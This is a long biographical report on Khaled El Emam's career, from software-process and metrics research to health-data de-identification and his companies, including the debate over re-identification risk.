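# Khaled El Emam: his career in software measurement, health data privacy and synthetic data

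## Who is Khaled El Emam, and what did he do before he worked on health data?

Khaled El Emam is a researcher in Ottawa who works on ways to share health data without exposing the patients in it. He is a professor of epidemiology and public health at the University of Ottawa and directs medical AI for its Faculty of Medicine. He also holds a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in medical AI. At the research institute of CHEO, Ottawa's children's hospital, he is a senior scientist and directs the Electronic Health Information Laboratory (EHIL). He has founded or co-founded eight companies, according to EHIL's biography of him, *Dr. Khaled El Emam*. Until about 2004, though, he mainly studied how to measure software quality and how to tell whether such measurements are any good.

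This report uses four terms from his later work. Secondary use is the use of health data for something other than the care of the patient it came from, such as research or training an AI model. De-identification, or anonymization, means removing or altering details in a dataset so that the people in it are hard to recognise. Re-identification risk is the probability that someone can correctly match a record in a shared dataset to a real person. Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to real records. A hospital that wants to share its records with outside researchers can de-identify them and estimate the remaining re-identification risk, or it can share synthetic records instead.

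The outline below follows El Emam's *Curriculum Vitae*, in a version of about 2017 on the European Medicines Agency's website.

| Years | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| 1987–1989 | Short engineering jobs at Toshiba (London), Yokogawa (Tokyo) and Honeywell (Glasgow) |
| 1989 | BEng in computer systems and electronics, King's College London |
| 1992–1994 | Research assistant, McGill University, Montreal |
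| 1994 | PhD in electronic and electrical engineering, King's College London |
| 1995–1996 | Researcher, Centre de Recherche Informatique de Montréal (CRIM) |
| 1996–1998 | Leader of the quantitative methods group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Kaiserslautern, Germany |
| 1999–2004 | Senior Research Officer, National Research Council of Canada, Ottawa |
| From 2004 | Senior scientist, CHEO Research Institute |
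| From 2005 | University of Ottawa, with a first Canada Research Chair (in electronic health information) until 2015 |
| From 2007 | Founder and chief executive of the company Privacy Analytics |

He gives years without months, lists no post between 1989 and 1992, and doesn't say when he began his doctorate. He was working in Montreal for the two years before King's awarded the degree, so he presumably finished the thesis there.

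His early collaborator in Montreal was Nazim Madhavji, who had posts at both McGill and CRIM. They studied requirements engineering, the stage of a project when developers work out what a system has to do. In *User Participation in the Requirements Engineering Process* (1996), El Emam, Quintin and Madhavji examined the common belief that this stage goes well only if future users take part. They proposed that the effect of participation depends on how much uncertainty surrounds the project, and tested this empirically. Most of his work over the next decade likewise used data to test beliefs that software engineers already acted on.

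### The SPICE trials

The largest such belief concerned software process assessment. Trained assessors visit an organisation, interview its staff, read its documents and grade how well it carries out practices such as design, testing and project planning. Buyers may use the grades to choose between suppliers, and software firms may use them to decide what to fix first. Several competing assessment methods existed by the early 1990s. An international project called SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination) set out to merge them into one standard, which became ISO/IEC 15504.

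While still at CRIM, El Emam worked with Dennis Goldenson of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to make the case for testing the draft. *SPICE* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1995) took up other researchers' complaint that committees had written software standards from conventional wisdom and expert opinion, with little evidence that the practices worked. Ideally the evidence would come before the standard, but SPICE could at least gather it at the same time, through a programme of trials.

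They wanted the trials to establish the reliability and validity of the assessment scores. Reliability is the extent to which repeating an assessment would give the same score. In classical measurement theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. El Emam and Goldenson looked for a coefficient of at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9. Below that, a buyer who rejects the lower-scoring of two suppliers may be acting on random error. Validity is the extent to which the score measures what it is supposed to measure, here good software practice.

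The first phase of the SPICE trials, in 1995, covered 35 assessments: 20 in Europe, 14 in the Pacific Rim and one in Canada. In *Description and Evaluation of the SPICE Phase One Trials Assessments*, El Emam and Goldenson reported the results of questionnaires completed afterwards by the lead assessors and the sponsors, the managers who had commissioned the assessments. Nearly all the sponsors thought the exercise at least worth its cost on balance, and 85% of the experienced assessors rated SPICE as at least somewhat better than other methods they knew. The respondents had run the assessments or paid for them, so their praise is weaker evidence than their complaints. Well over 30% of sponsors reported that the results named problems that were not really problems, and a similar share reported that the results had missed real ones. National standards bodies received the trial report before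 they voted on the draft, and at least two of them cited it in their comments.

Satisfaction surveys cannot establish reliability, which requires two people to grade the same thing separately. El Emam arranged this after he moved to Kaiserslautern. He wrote *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* with Lionel Briand, a colleague at Fraunhofer, and Robert Smith of the European Software Institute in Spain. The paper is based on one assessment from 1996 at a British aircraft manufacturer with 5,000 employees. The assessed projects produced software for the test rigs on which engineers try out an aircraft's electronics before installing them.

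The assessment covered 15 processes in 21 instances (some processes came up in more than one project). For each instance, one assessor from inside the company and one from outside attended the same interview, took separate notes and graded each practice before they talked to each other. They graded each practice as not, partially, largely or fully adequate.

Raw agreement flatters such a comparison, because two people who mostly give the same grade will often coincide by luck. El Emam and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that medical researchers apply to doctors' diagnoses:

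κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They set the minimum at 0.4, the bottom of the "moderate" band on a scale taken from other disciplines, and acknowledged that this was only a starting point.

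The pairs agreed perfectly on four of the fifteen processes. Five more met the minimum, and six failed for very different reasons. On integrating and testing software, the two assessors agreed on 94% of grades, but nearly all of those were the same grade, which left too little variation for kappa to measure agreement beyond chance. On two other processes, coding and peer review, the assessors' grades differed without either assessor being consistently harsher.

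In the remaining three, one assessor graded systematically lower than the other. For software maintenance, the insider, who was the company's Chief Systems Designer, gave the lower grades, and the two assessors agreed no better than chance. The same outsider gave the lower grades for both quality assurance and process definition. One insider defended his higher grades by saying he knew things the interviewees had not mentioned.

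The study covered one visit to one company, with few grades per process, so it could not show how often assessors disagree in general. But the result mattered in practice because three of the 35 assessments in the first phase had only one assessor, which the newer SPICE guidance explicitly allowed. El Emam and colleagues concluded that assessors should pool their findings and reach a consensus before they issue a grade.

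El Emam next studied the validity of the capability scores with Andreas Birk, another Fraunhofer researcher. Over two years, they collected scores and questionnaire answers about performance from projects around the world. In *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (1999), they counted a link between capability and performance only where the correlation reached 0.3 and passed a significance test adjusted for the number of comparisons. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, a high score for software design went with better results on five of six measures: budget, schedule, customer satisfaction, meeting the requirements and staff morale. The sixth, productivity, rose with the score for integration and testing. In smaller organisations, the only link was between the design score and keeping to schedule.

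El Emam and Birk suggested that the gap might exist because the scale suits small firms badly or because formal process matters less to them. Correlations of this kind also don't show whether good process produces good projects or well-run companies tend to have both. They are still better evidence than the success stories the field had relied on, because, as El Emam and Birk pointed out, firms whose improvement programmes fail rarely report it.

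### Class size and the validity of software metrics

By then El Emam had moved to the National Research Council in Ottawa, where he wrote his most disputed paper in software engineering. His co-authors were Saida Benlarbi and Nishith Goel of Cistel Technology, an Ottawa company.

In object-oriented programming, a class is a unit of code that bundles data with the procedures, or methods, that work on it. Researchers in the 1990s proposed dozens of metrics for classes, such as how many methods a class has, how many other classes it depends on (its coupling), and how deep it sits in a hierarchy. They hoped high values would point to the classes most likely to contain faults, so that testers could concentrate on them. To validate a metric, researchers usually checked whether faulty classes scored higher on it, and many metrics passed this test.

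In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999), El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel suspected that these studies mostly showed that big classes have more bugs. Class size would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences two things and so makes them look connected. A long class tends to have more methods and more links to other classes, and it also has more lines in which somebody can make a mistake.

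They illustrated the point with invented numbers for 220 classes, in which coupling looks dangerous only because most high-coupling classes are large. Of the 110 classes with high coupling, 91 are faulty, compared with 19 of the 110 with low coupling. The odds of a fault are therefore 91 to 19 in the first group and 19 to 91 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 22.9, which looks like overwhelming evidence against coupling when size is ignored. Among the large classes, however, 90 of 99 high-coupling classes and 10 of 11 low-coupling classes are faulty, or 91% of each. Among the small ones, the figures are 1 of 11 and 9 of 99, or 9% of each. The odds ratio within each size group is exactly 1, so coupling makes no difference once size is taken into account.

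The real data came from a telecommunications framework written in C++. Users had reported failures in the field, and the developers had traced these to 192 faults in 70 of the 174 classes. El Emam and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions for each metric, one without size and one with it:

log(odds of a fault) = b₀ + b₁ × metric

log(odds of a fault) = b₀ + b₁ × metric + b₂ × lines of code

To make the metrics comparable, they calculated how the odds change when a metric rises by one standard deviation, s. The odds are multiplied by e raised to the power b₁s. One metric, weighted methods per class, counts a class's methods and gives more weight to complicated ones. Its b₁ in the first model was 0.028 and s works out at just under 20, so the multiplier was 1.74. When they added lines of code to the model, b₁ fell to −0.011 and the multiplier to 0.80. This would suggest that more methods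 meant fewer faults, but the coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.31). The results for the other metrics were similar.

| Metric | What it counts | Multiplier without size | Multiplier with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | Methods, weighted by complexity | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class | Own methods plus those they call directly | 1.84 | 0.73 |
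| Methods added | New methods in a subclass | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling between objects | Other classes it is linked to | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion | Pairs of methods that share no data, less the pairs that do | 1.33 | 1.11 |

None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from 1. Two other metrics showed no association with faults even before controlling for size, and three more had too few non-zero values to analyse.

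This result could be unreliable because weighted methods per class and lines of code had a rank correlation of 0.88 in these data, and a regression struggles to separate the effects of two quantities that move together so closely. El Emam and colleagues ran a standard diagnostic for this problem and got a value of 7.6, below the conventional threshold of 30. The pattern also held when they repeated the analysis on 159 classes and accounted for who had written each one. Even so, a non-significant coefficient from 174 classes is weak evidence that an effect is absent, and they did not present it as proof. When they re-analysed another team's data on 32 classes, several design metrics were still associated with faults after they controlled for size. They asked researchers to revisit earlier validation studies and always control for size in future ones.

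A journal version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2001, with S. Rai as a fourth author. Two years later the same journal published a reply by William Evanco of Drexel University, *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*. Evanco (2003) argued that size is not a confounder, because a confounder must causally precede the factor under study. Developers can measure many of these metrics at least as early as size, so he saw no reason to treat size as coming first. He added that putting size into the same model as the metrics can make the model misspecified and internally inconsistent.

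The objection is a serious one. Suppose a designer gives a class thirty methods, the methods take two thousand lines to write, and the lines contain the bugs. Size is then a mediator, a step in the causal chain from methods to faults, and holding it constant hides a real effect. Regression output looks the same whether size is a mediator or a confounder, so nobody can tell from the 1999 numbers which it is. The dispute matters less to somebody who only wants to know which classes to test first. If a count of lines ranks the classes as well as an elaborate metric does, that person doesn't need the metric, whatever causes the faults.

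Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) later tested the size effect on more software in *Does class size matter?* They examined 23 Java systems with about 2.5 million lines of code in total, whereas the original study examined one system. They tested whether size mediated the link between each of seven metrics and faults, and estimated the effects by resampling each dataset 5,000 times. They found a reasonably consistent mediating effect only for coupling between objects, where it appeared in 13 of the 23 systems. For weighted methods per class, they found the effect in very few systems. They advised testing for a size effect in one's own data before deciding whether to control for it.

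How badly this damages El Emam's position largely depends on how Tahir and colleagues counted. They accepted size as a mediator only where the metric also kept a significant direct effect. In Mylyn, one of their larger systems, the total effect of weighted methods per class on the number of faults was 0.0037. The part running through size was 0.0043, and the direct remainder was −0.0005 and not significant. The whole association ran through size, as El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel had reported for their own system, but Tahir and colleagues recorded it as a case without mediation. Their tally of one metric in seven therefore probably understates how often size accounts for the association. The variation they found between systems is still a real problem for the rule that everyone should always control for size. The narrower warning, that a metric tested alone has not yet been validated, seems to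 me to survive both Evanco and the larger sample.

### The "top scholar" ranking and his co-authors

El Emam's biographies, including the one at the CHEO Research Institute, say that the *Journal of Systems and Software* ranked him the top systems and software engineering scholar worldwide in 2003 and 2004. This is accurate, but the journal's annual ranking counted only the papers each scholar had published over the previous five years in six journals: the *Journal of Systems and Software* itself, *Information and Software Technology*, *Software Practice and Experience*, *IEEE Software* and the two *Transactions* on software engineering from the professional societies ACM and IEEE. The compilers did not consider citations or quality, and their list of journals came from a 1991 poll of the editorial board.

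*An assessment of systems and software engineering scholars and institutions (1998–2002)* (Glass and Chen, 2003) ranked El Emam first, as did the survey for 1999–2003. The next survey, *An Assessment of Systems and Software Engineering Scholars and Institutions (2000–2004)* (Tse, Chen and Glass, 2006), ranked him second with 7.8 points, 0.1 points behind Hai Zhuge of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An older biography, Expertise Finder's *Khaled El Emam, University of Ottawa*, adds second places for 2002 and 2005, so the years he cites appear to be the ones after each five-year window. The rankings are good evidence that he was extremely productive in the field's main journals. Evidence of his influence has to come from elsewhere, such as the fact that researchers were still re-testing the class-size result twenty years later.

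He did much of that work with co-authors, some of whom ranked near him in the 2000–2004 survey. Barbara Kitchenham, who ranked fourth, led a 2002 set of guidelines for empirical research in software engineering to which he contributed. Briand ranked fifth. El Emam and Goldenson continued to work together on SPICE through the second phase of trials, which they wrote up in 2001 with H-W. Jung and R. Hunter. With Oliver Laitenberger, he studied how inspectors find defects in code, including how to use the overlap between the defects two inspectors found to estimate how many they both missed. He continued to publish on software defects after he changed fields, and his papers with A. G. Koru on how faults increase with module size appeared as late as 2010.

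Tse and colleagues also asked each of their top scholars for a few keywords. El Emam, by then at the University of Ottawa, gave software quality and measurement, risk management, and health informatics.

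## How did he come to health privacy, and how did his laboratory measure the risk to patients?

El Emam moved into health data when he joined the CHEO Research Institute in 2004 and the University of Ottawa in 2005. He founded his laboratory, EHIL, at about the same time. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators that gave EHIL an award in 2026, dates the laboratory's work from 2005. Until 2015 he held the Canada Research Chair in electronic health information, a professorship that the federal government funds for a fixed, renewable term so that its holder can concentrate on research.

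After moving to health privacy, El Emam continued to test rules that practitioners already followed. Ethics boards often told researchers to de-identify patient records before studying them, and many researchers did so using rules of thumb from US regulations, funding agencies and professional bodies. El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information*, examined whether these rules make records hard to link back to patients.

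Meanwhile, health research was moving from paper to databases. For *The Use of Electronic Data Capture Tools in Clinical Trials* (2009), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues surveyed the Canadian coordinators of 331 trials that ran in 2006 and 2007, and 259 replied. They counted a trial as using electronic data capture only if its sites could both send data electronically to a central database and query it, so typing up faxed forms didn't count. They estimated that 41% of trials met this definition, about twice the 20% suggested by earlier, weaker surveys. Once a trial's records are in one database, it is easy to send them to another research team and to expose the patients' private information.

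### How the method works

Removing names and health card numbers doesn't make a record anonymous. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released insurance claims for 135,000 people with their names removed but their sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code left in. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought a voter list for $20, matched it to the claims on those three details and found the governor's medical record. Such details are called quasi-identifiers. An outsider may know them and can combine them to identify someone, even though they don't name anybody.

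El Emam's approach is to measure how much the quasi-identifiers reveal, then make them less precise until the risk is acceptable. He and Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, described it for a general audience in *Dispelling the Myths Surrounding De-identification* (2011).

Suppose a hospital wants to share these eight invented records.

| Exact age | Sex | City | Diagnosis | Age band | Group size | Chance of a correct match |
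|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | F | Ottawa | Asthma | 30–39 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 34 | F | Ottawa | Asthma | 30–39 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 38 | F | Ottawa | Asthma | 30–39 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 52 | M | Kingston | Diabetes | 50–59 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 55 | M | Kingston | Asthma | 50–59 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 57 | M | Kingston | Heart failure | 50–59 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 59 | M | Kingston | Diabetes | 50–59 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 83 | M | Kingston | Stroke | 80–89 | 1 | 1 |

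The analyst first decides what an outsider could plausibly know, here age, sex and city. Records that share all three form a group, called an equivalence class. Someone who knows that a neighbour is in the data can find the neighbour's group but has to guess which record is the neighbour's, so the chance of being right is one divided by the size of the group. With exact ages, every patient is alone in a group and the chance is 1.

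The hospital then sets a threshold, say one in three. Replacing exact ages with ten-year bands, an example of generalisation, brings seven of the eight records within the threshold. The 83-year-old is still alone in his band, so the hospital can either suppress his record or widen the bands to "under 50" and "50 and over". The wider bands put him in a group of five, but researchers then learn less about everybody's age.

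If the hospital suppresses his record, the other seven are 3-anonymous. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others, which limits the chance of a correct match to 1/k. Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998. El Emam and his colleagues worked on applying it to real health data, including how to estimate group sizes in the wider population and how to find the generalisation that loses the least information.

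The example also contains a leak that k-anonymity doesn't stop. All three Ottawa women have asthma, so anyone who knows that a 34-year-old woman from Ottawa is in the data learns her diagnosis without finding her record. Specialists call this attribute disclosure.

No single threshold suits every release. Cavoukian and El Emam gave groups of five as an example, which means a maximum re-identification chance of 0.2. They also advised data holders to consider how sensitive the records are, whether the recipient has the motive and skill to re-identify anyone, and what the recipient has agreed to. A university team that signs a contract against re-identification and accepts audits can therefore receive more detailed data than the public.

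### The Heritage Health Prize

A public download is the hardest case, because the data holder has little control over who receives the records. In April 2011 the Heritage Provider Network, a Californian health maintenance organisation, offered $3 million for the best prediction of how many days its patients would spend in hospital the following year. To download three years of insurance claims, entrants only had to accept the contest rules, which prohibited re-identification. In *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* (2012), El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues explained how they had prepared these records, which covered 113,000 patients and nearly 2.7 million claims.

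Heritage set the threshold at 0.05, so each group had to contain at least 20 people. Those 20 were counted among all Heritage members, because an outsider would not know which members were in the contest data. If the data included one member in five, for example, a group of four records would represent about 20 members.

The team allowed 0.8% of records to exceed the threshold. They derived this from Safe Harbor, the simpler of two de-identification standards under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail, such as names, full dates and full ZIP codes. (Under the other standard, an expert certifies that the risk is very small.) Earlier studies had found that about 0.04% of people, or one in 2,500, remain unique in Safe Harbor data. One record that is certain to be matched gives the same expected number of matches as 20 records that each have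 a 0.05 probability of being matched, and 20 in 2,500 is 0.8%.

No threshold would adequately protect some patients, so the team removed people with HIV, people who had had abortions and people with rare, visible diseases. They also removed some claims from patients who had unusually many. An algorithm then searched the possible combinations of generalisations for the one that met the threshold with the least loss of information. The published data gave ages in ten-year bands up to 80 and sorted diagnoses into 45 groups.

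To check the result, a programmer who had not worked on the algorithm wrote a program to simulate an attack. It picked a Heritage member at random, assumed that the attacker knew up to five values of each quasi-identifier in that person's claims, and looked for a match. It found the right patient in 0.84% of 10,000 attempts. When the team assumed that the attacker knew up to fifteen values of each, plus every detail of one claim, the rate rose to 3.87%, still below 5%.

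### The fourteen known attacks

A simulation only covers the attacks that its designers think of, so the record of real attacks matters too. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) tried to collect all of them in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. Elizabeth Jonker and Luk Arbuckle worked with El Emam at CHEO, and Bradley Malin was at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. From about 1,500 articles, they found fourteen attacks in which somebody had re-identified people, including six that involved health data.

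On average the attackers matched 26% of records across all the datasets and 34% in the health datasets. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 5% to 48% for all the datasets and from 0% to 74% for the health datasets. A rate could be calculated for five of the health attacks, and two small ones account for almost all of the 34% average. In one, an expert witness identified 18 of 20 cancer patients, and in the other, researchers identified 79% of 550 people. The other three rates were below one in 3,000, but in two of these cases the attacker identified a single person, and some attackers only wanted to show that people could be identified.

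Only two of the fourteen attacks in the review were on data that met an existing standard. One used a sample of the UK census. The other, which the US health department commissioned, was on about 15,000 patient records that met Safe Harbor. A team of statisticians compared the records with commercial databases and correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%.

El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge whether de-identification works. This seems right, since the case for properly de-identified health data rested on a single attack. El Emam was less cautious in public. Medical Xpress quoted him in *Anonymization remains a powerful approach to protecting the privacy of health information* (2011) as saying that the review did not support claims of high re-identification rates. But the average rates in the review were high. It had too little evidence to show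 whether the rates were high or low for data de-identified to a standard.

He also had a commercial interest in the answer. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added to the review's competing interests that he had founded Privacy Analytics, the de-identification company he had run since 2007. Anyone can check the counts in the review against the original articles, so the omission matters more for his public statements than for the data.

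### The dispute over whether de-identification works

In 2009 the legal scholar Paul Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* that anonymization had failed and that lawmakers should stop relying on it. Cavoukian and El Emam replied that people lock their doors even though a skilled burglar can get in. They argued more persuasively that if data holders believed Ohm, some would stop sharing records for research, and others would share or store identifiable records because they saw no reason to de-identify them. Asking every patient for consent is often impossible, and it biases research because people who consent differ from those who don't in age, income and severity of disease.

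In a second paper, *De-identification Protocols*, Cavoukian and El Emam (2014) conceded that there was no effective method for de-identifying genetic data but otherwise kept their position. They discussed a newer attack in which Sweeney used 81 news stories about people in hospital to search Washington State's discharge data, and found 35 of those people. They fairly pointed out that the data included full ZIP codes and ages in months, and so met neither HIPAA standard. But they also divided the 35 by all 600,000 records to get a re-identification rate of 0.0058%, which is a bad calculation because Sweeney had looked for only 81 people.

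The best-known criticism came in July 2014 from two computer scientists at Princeton University. In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) responded to a report that Cavoukian had written with Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. El Emam was not an author of that report, but it presented his Heritage work as a model. Arvind Narayanan knew the Heritage data because the contest's organisers had asked him to look for weaknesses in them.

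Narayanan and Felten argued that any re-identification probability depends on arbitrary assumptions about what the attacker knows. El Emam's team had assumed, for instance, that an attacker would not know whether a patient had a heart attack before breaking an arm. A friend would know this, and so might anyone who read the patient's online reviews. Narayanan and Felten wrote that for detailed data, such a probability is at best a weak lower bound on the risk.

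To show how much the assumptions matter, Narayanan (2011), in *An Adversarial Analysis of the Reidentifiability of the Heritage Health Prize Dataset*, had assumed an attacker who knew a patient's sex, age band and seven diagnosis codes, with the year of each. About a quarter of patients had seven or more codes. He extended a trend line from the contest sample to a population of ten million and estimated that half of this group would be unique, or 12.5% of all patients.

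In *De-Identification*, El Emam and Arbuckle replied that hardly anyone knows seven of another person's diagnosis codes, and that an attacker who did would have little left to learn. Narayanan had conceded much the same in 2011, writing that re-identification poses no privacy risk to members whose conditions the attacker already knows. The gap between the two percentages also overstates how far the two sides disagree about attackers, because the percentages measure different things. The 0.84% allows for the chance that the target isn't in the data, while the 12.5% is the share of people in the data whom a well-informed attacker could single out.

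El Emam and Arbuckle added that statistical agencies had used risk estimates for decades to release census data, and that Narayanan had not re-identified a single person. The second point is weak because Narayanan reported that he had no time for a full attack, although he did think large-scale re-identification was unlikely.

Another of Narayanan's findings is a more serious problem for the method than the 12.5%. In the data, codes replaced the names of doctors and laboratories. By linking providers who shared patients, he found 180 clusters, most of which appeared to be hospitals, and he thought that public directories would reveal which ones. Most clusters had only a few hundred patients, so an attacker who knew the hospital would need far fewer medical details to identify a patient. El Emam's list of quasi-identifiers did not include the provider codes, and the calculation counts only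 the routes to identification that the analyst has listed.

El Emam and Arbuckle wrote that Heritage decided to release the data because the attack had failed. But Narayanan wrote that he received the data too late to affect the release, and his report is dated seven weeks after the contest opened. His analysis does seem to have affected a later version of the data. He analysed about 145,000 patients, whereas the 2012 paper describes 113,000. The paper also cites his analysis and says that the team removed provider codes wherever fewer than 20 providers shared a pattern of treatment.

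Castro joined in with ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014), which compared the critics to Lord Kelvin, who had declared flying machines impossible. Yet Narayanan and Felten had written that if the data were going to be public, El Emam's team had de-identified them as well as anyone could. They doubted that detailed records should be public on these terms. In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) added that nobody can recall a released dataset, and that it becomes easier to attack as other data appear. They preferred methods with provable guarantees. The main one is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's presence barely changes the results, whatever an attacker knows. The noise makes the results less accurate, as Narayanan and Felten acknowledged.

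El Emam and Arbuckle blamed most failures on data holders who don't use known methods. They referred readers to two books from 2013, *Guide to the De-Identification of Personal Health Information*, which El Emam wrote alone, and *Anonymizing Health Data*, which he wrote with Arbuckle. A third book from that year, *Risky Business*, includes a chapter by the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones. Arbuckle and El Emam published *Building an Anonymization Pipeline* in 2020.

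### What has happened since

Risk thresholds have become part of drug regulation. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada both describe a quantitative approach in their guidance on publishing trial reports, but *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (2020) notes that manufacturers were slow to adopt it. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* (2022) describes one drug company that applies a threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven, to its journal articles.

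Other research has weakened two of the defenders' assumptions. One is that an attacker can't be sure of a match when the data cover only a sample of the population. Massive Science's *Your anonymized data might not be as anonymous as you thought* reports on a statistical model suggesting that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, even in a very incomplete dataset. That figure doesn't apply to the Heritage data, which had only two such attributes, age band and sex, but it is a reason against relying on sampling to protect more detailed releases.

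The other assumption is that legal terms deter attackers. After supposedly anonymous Australian Medicare records were downloaded 1,500 times, the government proposed to make re-identification a crime. According to *Criminal Prohibition of Wrongful Re‑identification* (2017), this was unlikely to restore the patients' privacy, because the authorities might never detect an offence.

The most direct recent test of current practice uses El Emam's own formulas. For *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues (2025) obtained 70 trial datasets that their holders considered anonymised. They calculated several risk scores from 0 to 1, including the average risk and the risk to the most exposed participant, and the mean scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.91. The datasets contained a median of four identifying details, most often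 age and sex, and the scores rose with the number of details. Rodriguez and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, and the scores do not account for contracts or access controls. Still, the results support El Emam's complaint that data holders neglect known methods. They also weaken the reassurance he drew from properly de-identified data, since much of the data researchers share may not be properly de-identified.

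Many data holders now restrict access as well. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still cites the 2011 review for its evidence on attacks, but it recommends secure environments that stop researchers from linking the records to outside data. Fourteen of the 70 trial datasets were available only in such environments. However, restricted access is slow. Rodriguez and colleagues waited an average of 270 days for datasets with access controls, compared with 8 days for open ones.

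## What did his companies sell, and what became of them?

El Emam has founded or co-founded at least four companies, each selling software for problems he also studied as a researcher. Larger foreign firms bought three of them, and he still runs the fourth.

| Company | Started | What it sold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialStat | 2001 | Software for collecting clinical-trial data | Jubilant Organosys (India) bought it in 2008 |
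| Privacy Analytics | 2007 | De-identification software, training and advice | IMS Health (US, now IQVIA) bought it in 2016 |
| Replica Analytics | 2019 or early 2020 | Software for generating synthetic data | Aetion (US) bought it in December 2021, and Datavant bought Aetion in 2025 |
| Woodway Assurance | 2025 | Software for assessing privacy risk | El Emam is chief executive |

### TrialStat

El Emam started TrialStat before he moved to CHEO. According to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Accelerating medical research drives rapid growth for Evidence Partners in Kanata*, his co-founders in 2001 were the lawyer Jonathan Barker and Peter O'Blenis, who had worked for several Ottawa technology firms. The company grew out of the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute while El Emam's main job was at the National Research Council. He was the company's chief scientist, according to an announcement by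 TrialStat (2007), and was leading a professional society's task force on a standard format for the trial data that drug companies send to US regulators.

TrialStat's main product, ClinicalAnalytics, was a system for electronic data capture. Research staff entered patients' results through a web browser, and the software could flag a test value that might indicate an adverse reaction to a drug. The company hosted the system, so customers had nothing to install. Barker, then the chief executive, said in IT World Canada's *TrialStat updates clinical trial software* that customers could run many kinds of trial without programmers.

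Jubilant Organosys paid 750,000 Canadian dollars for the product, as Taylor (2008) reported in *Jubilant buys into EDC sector*. That is a small sum for seven years of work, but the software lasted. Jubilant Biosys says more than 500 trials have used TrialStat software, and a company called TrialStat Solutions still sells trial software. O'Blenis and Barker took a different product with them, a tool for sorting through published studies, and built a new company, Evidence Partners, on it in 2009. El Emam was not one of its founders.

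### Privacy Analytics

El Emam started Privacy Analytics in 2007 as a spin-off from his laboratory. The company sold software that used the laboratory's approach to measuring and reducing re-identification risk, along with training and advice. Its first seed investor was FACIT, a business trust that the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research set up to turn local discoveries into companies. By 2016 its customers included half of the healthcare companies in the Fortune 50, a list of the largest US firms.

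FACIT's *Privacy Analytics Acquired by IMS Health* (2016) announced the sale on 26 May 2016 without giving the price. IMS Health had about 15,000 employees and one of the world's largest collections of de-identified patient data. It used these records to study patterns of disease and the safety of medicines for drug companies, insurers and governments. Such records are called real-world data because they come from ordinary care or billing rather than clinical trials. IMS could sell this work only if customers trusted the de-identification.

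El Emam gave his reasons to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that building a worldwide business alone would have taken a long time, and that IMS let the company expand quickly. He also praised IMS for helping organisations find uses for their data, including in sales and marketing. The method that lets a hospital share records with researchers is therefore just as useful to a company that makes money from patient data.

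IMS Health merged with the contract research company Quintiles later in 2016, and the combined firm took the name IQVIA in 2017. Privacy Analytics kept its own brand. El Emam stayed on to run it until the end of 2019, according to the IAPP's *Khaled El Emam*.

The merged company's privacy claims have drawn criticism. *Commercializing Personal Health Information* (2023) analysed documents about commercial databases of Canadian primary care records, including one from QuintilesIMS, as IQVIA was then called. The documents implied that privacy software had eliminated the risk of re-identification, not just reduced it. El Emam's own method only keeps the risk below a set limit, and the marketing seems to have omitted this qualification.

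### Replica Analytics

His next company, Replica Analytics, sold software for generating synthetic patient records. The CHEO Research Institute (2022) dates its founding to 2019, but the Ottawa Business Journal's *‘Synthetic data’ software maker Replica Analytics bought by New York firm* dates it to early 2020. The earlier date is more likely, because the copyright notices in the company's *Synthetic Data The Future of Data Sharing* (2022) begin in 2019. If that date is right, El Emam co-founded Replica while he was still running Privacy Analytics for IQVIA.

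FACIT backed him again in June 2020, as part of a pre-seed round of over $1 million. A group of angel investors also contributed, as did Mitacs, a Canadian non-profit that supports research partnerships between companies and universities, according to FinSMEs' *Replica Analytics Raises Over $1M in Pre-Seed Funding* (2020). Nina Capital, a Barcelona firm that invests in young health technology companies, led a seed round in 2021.

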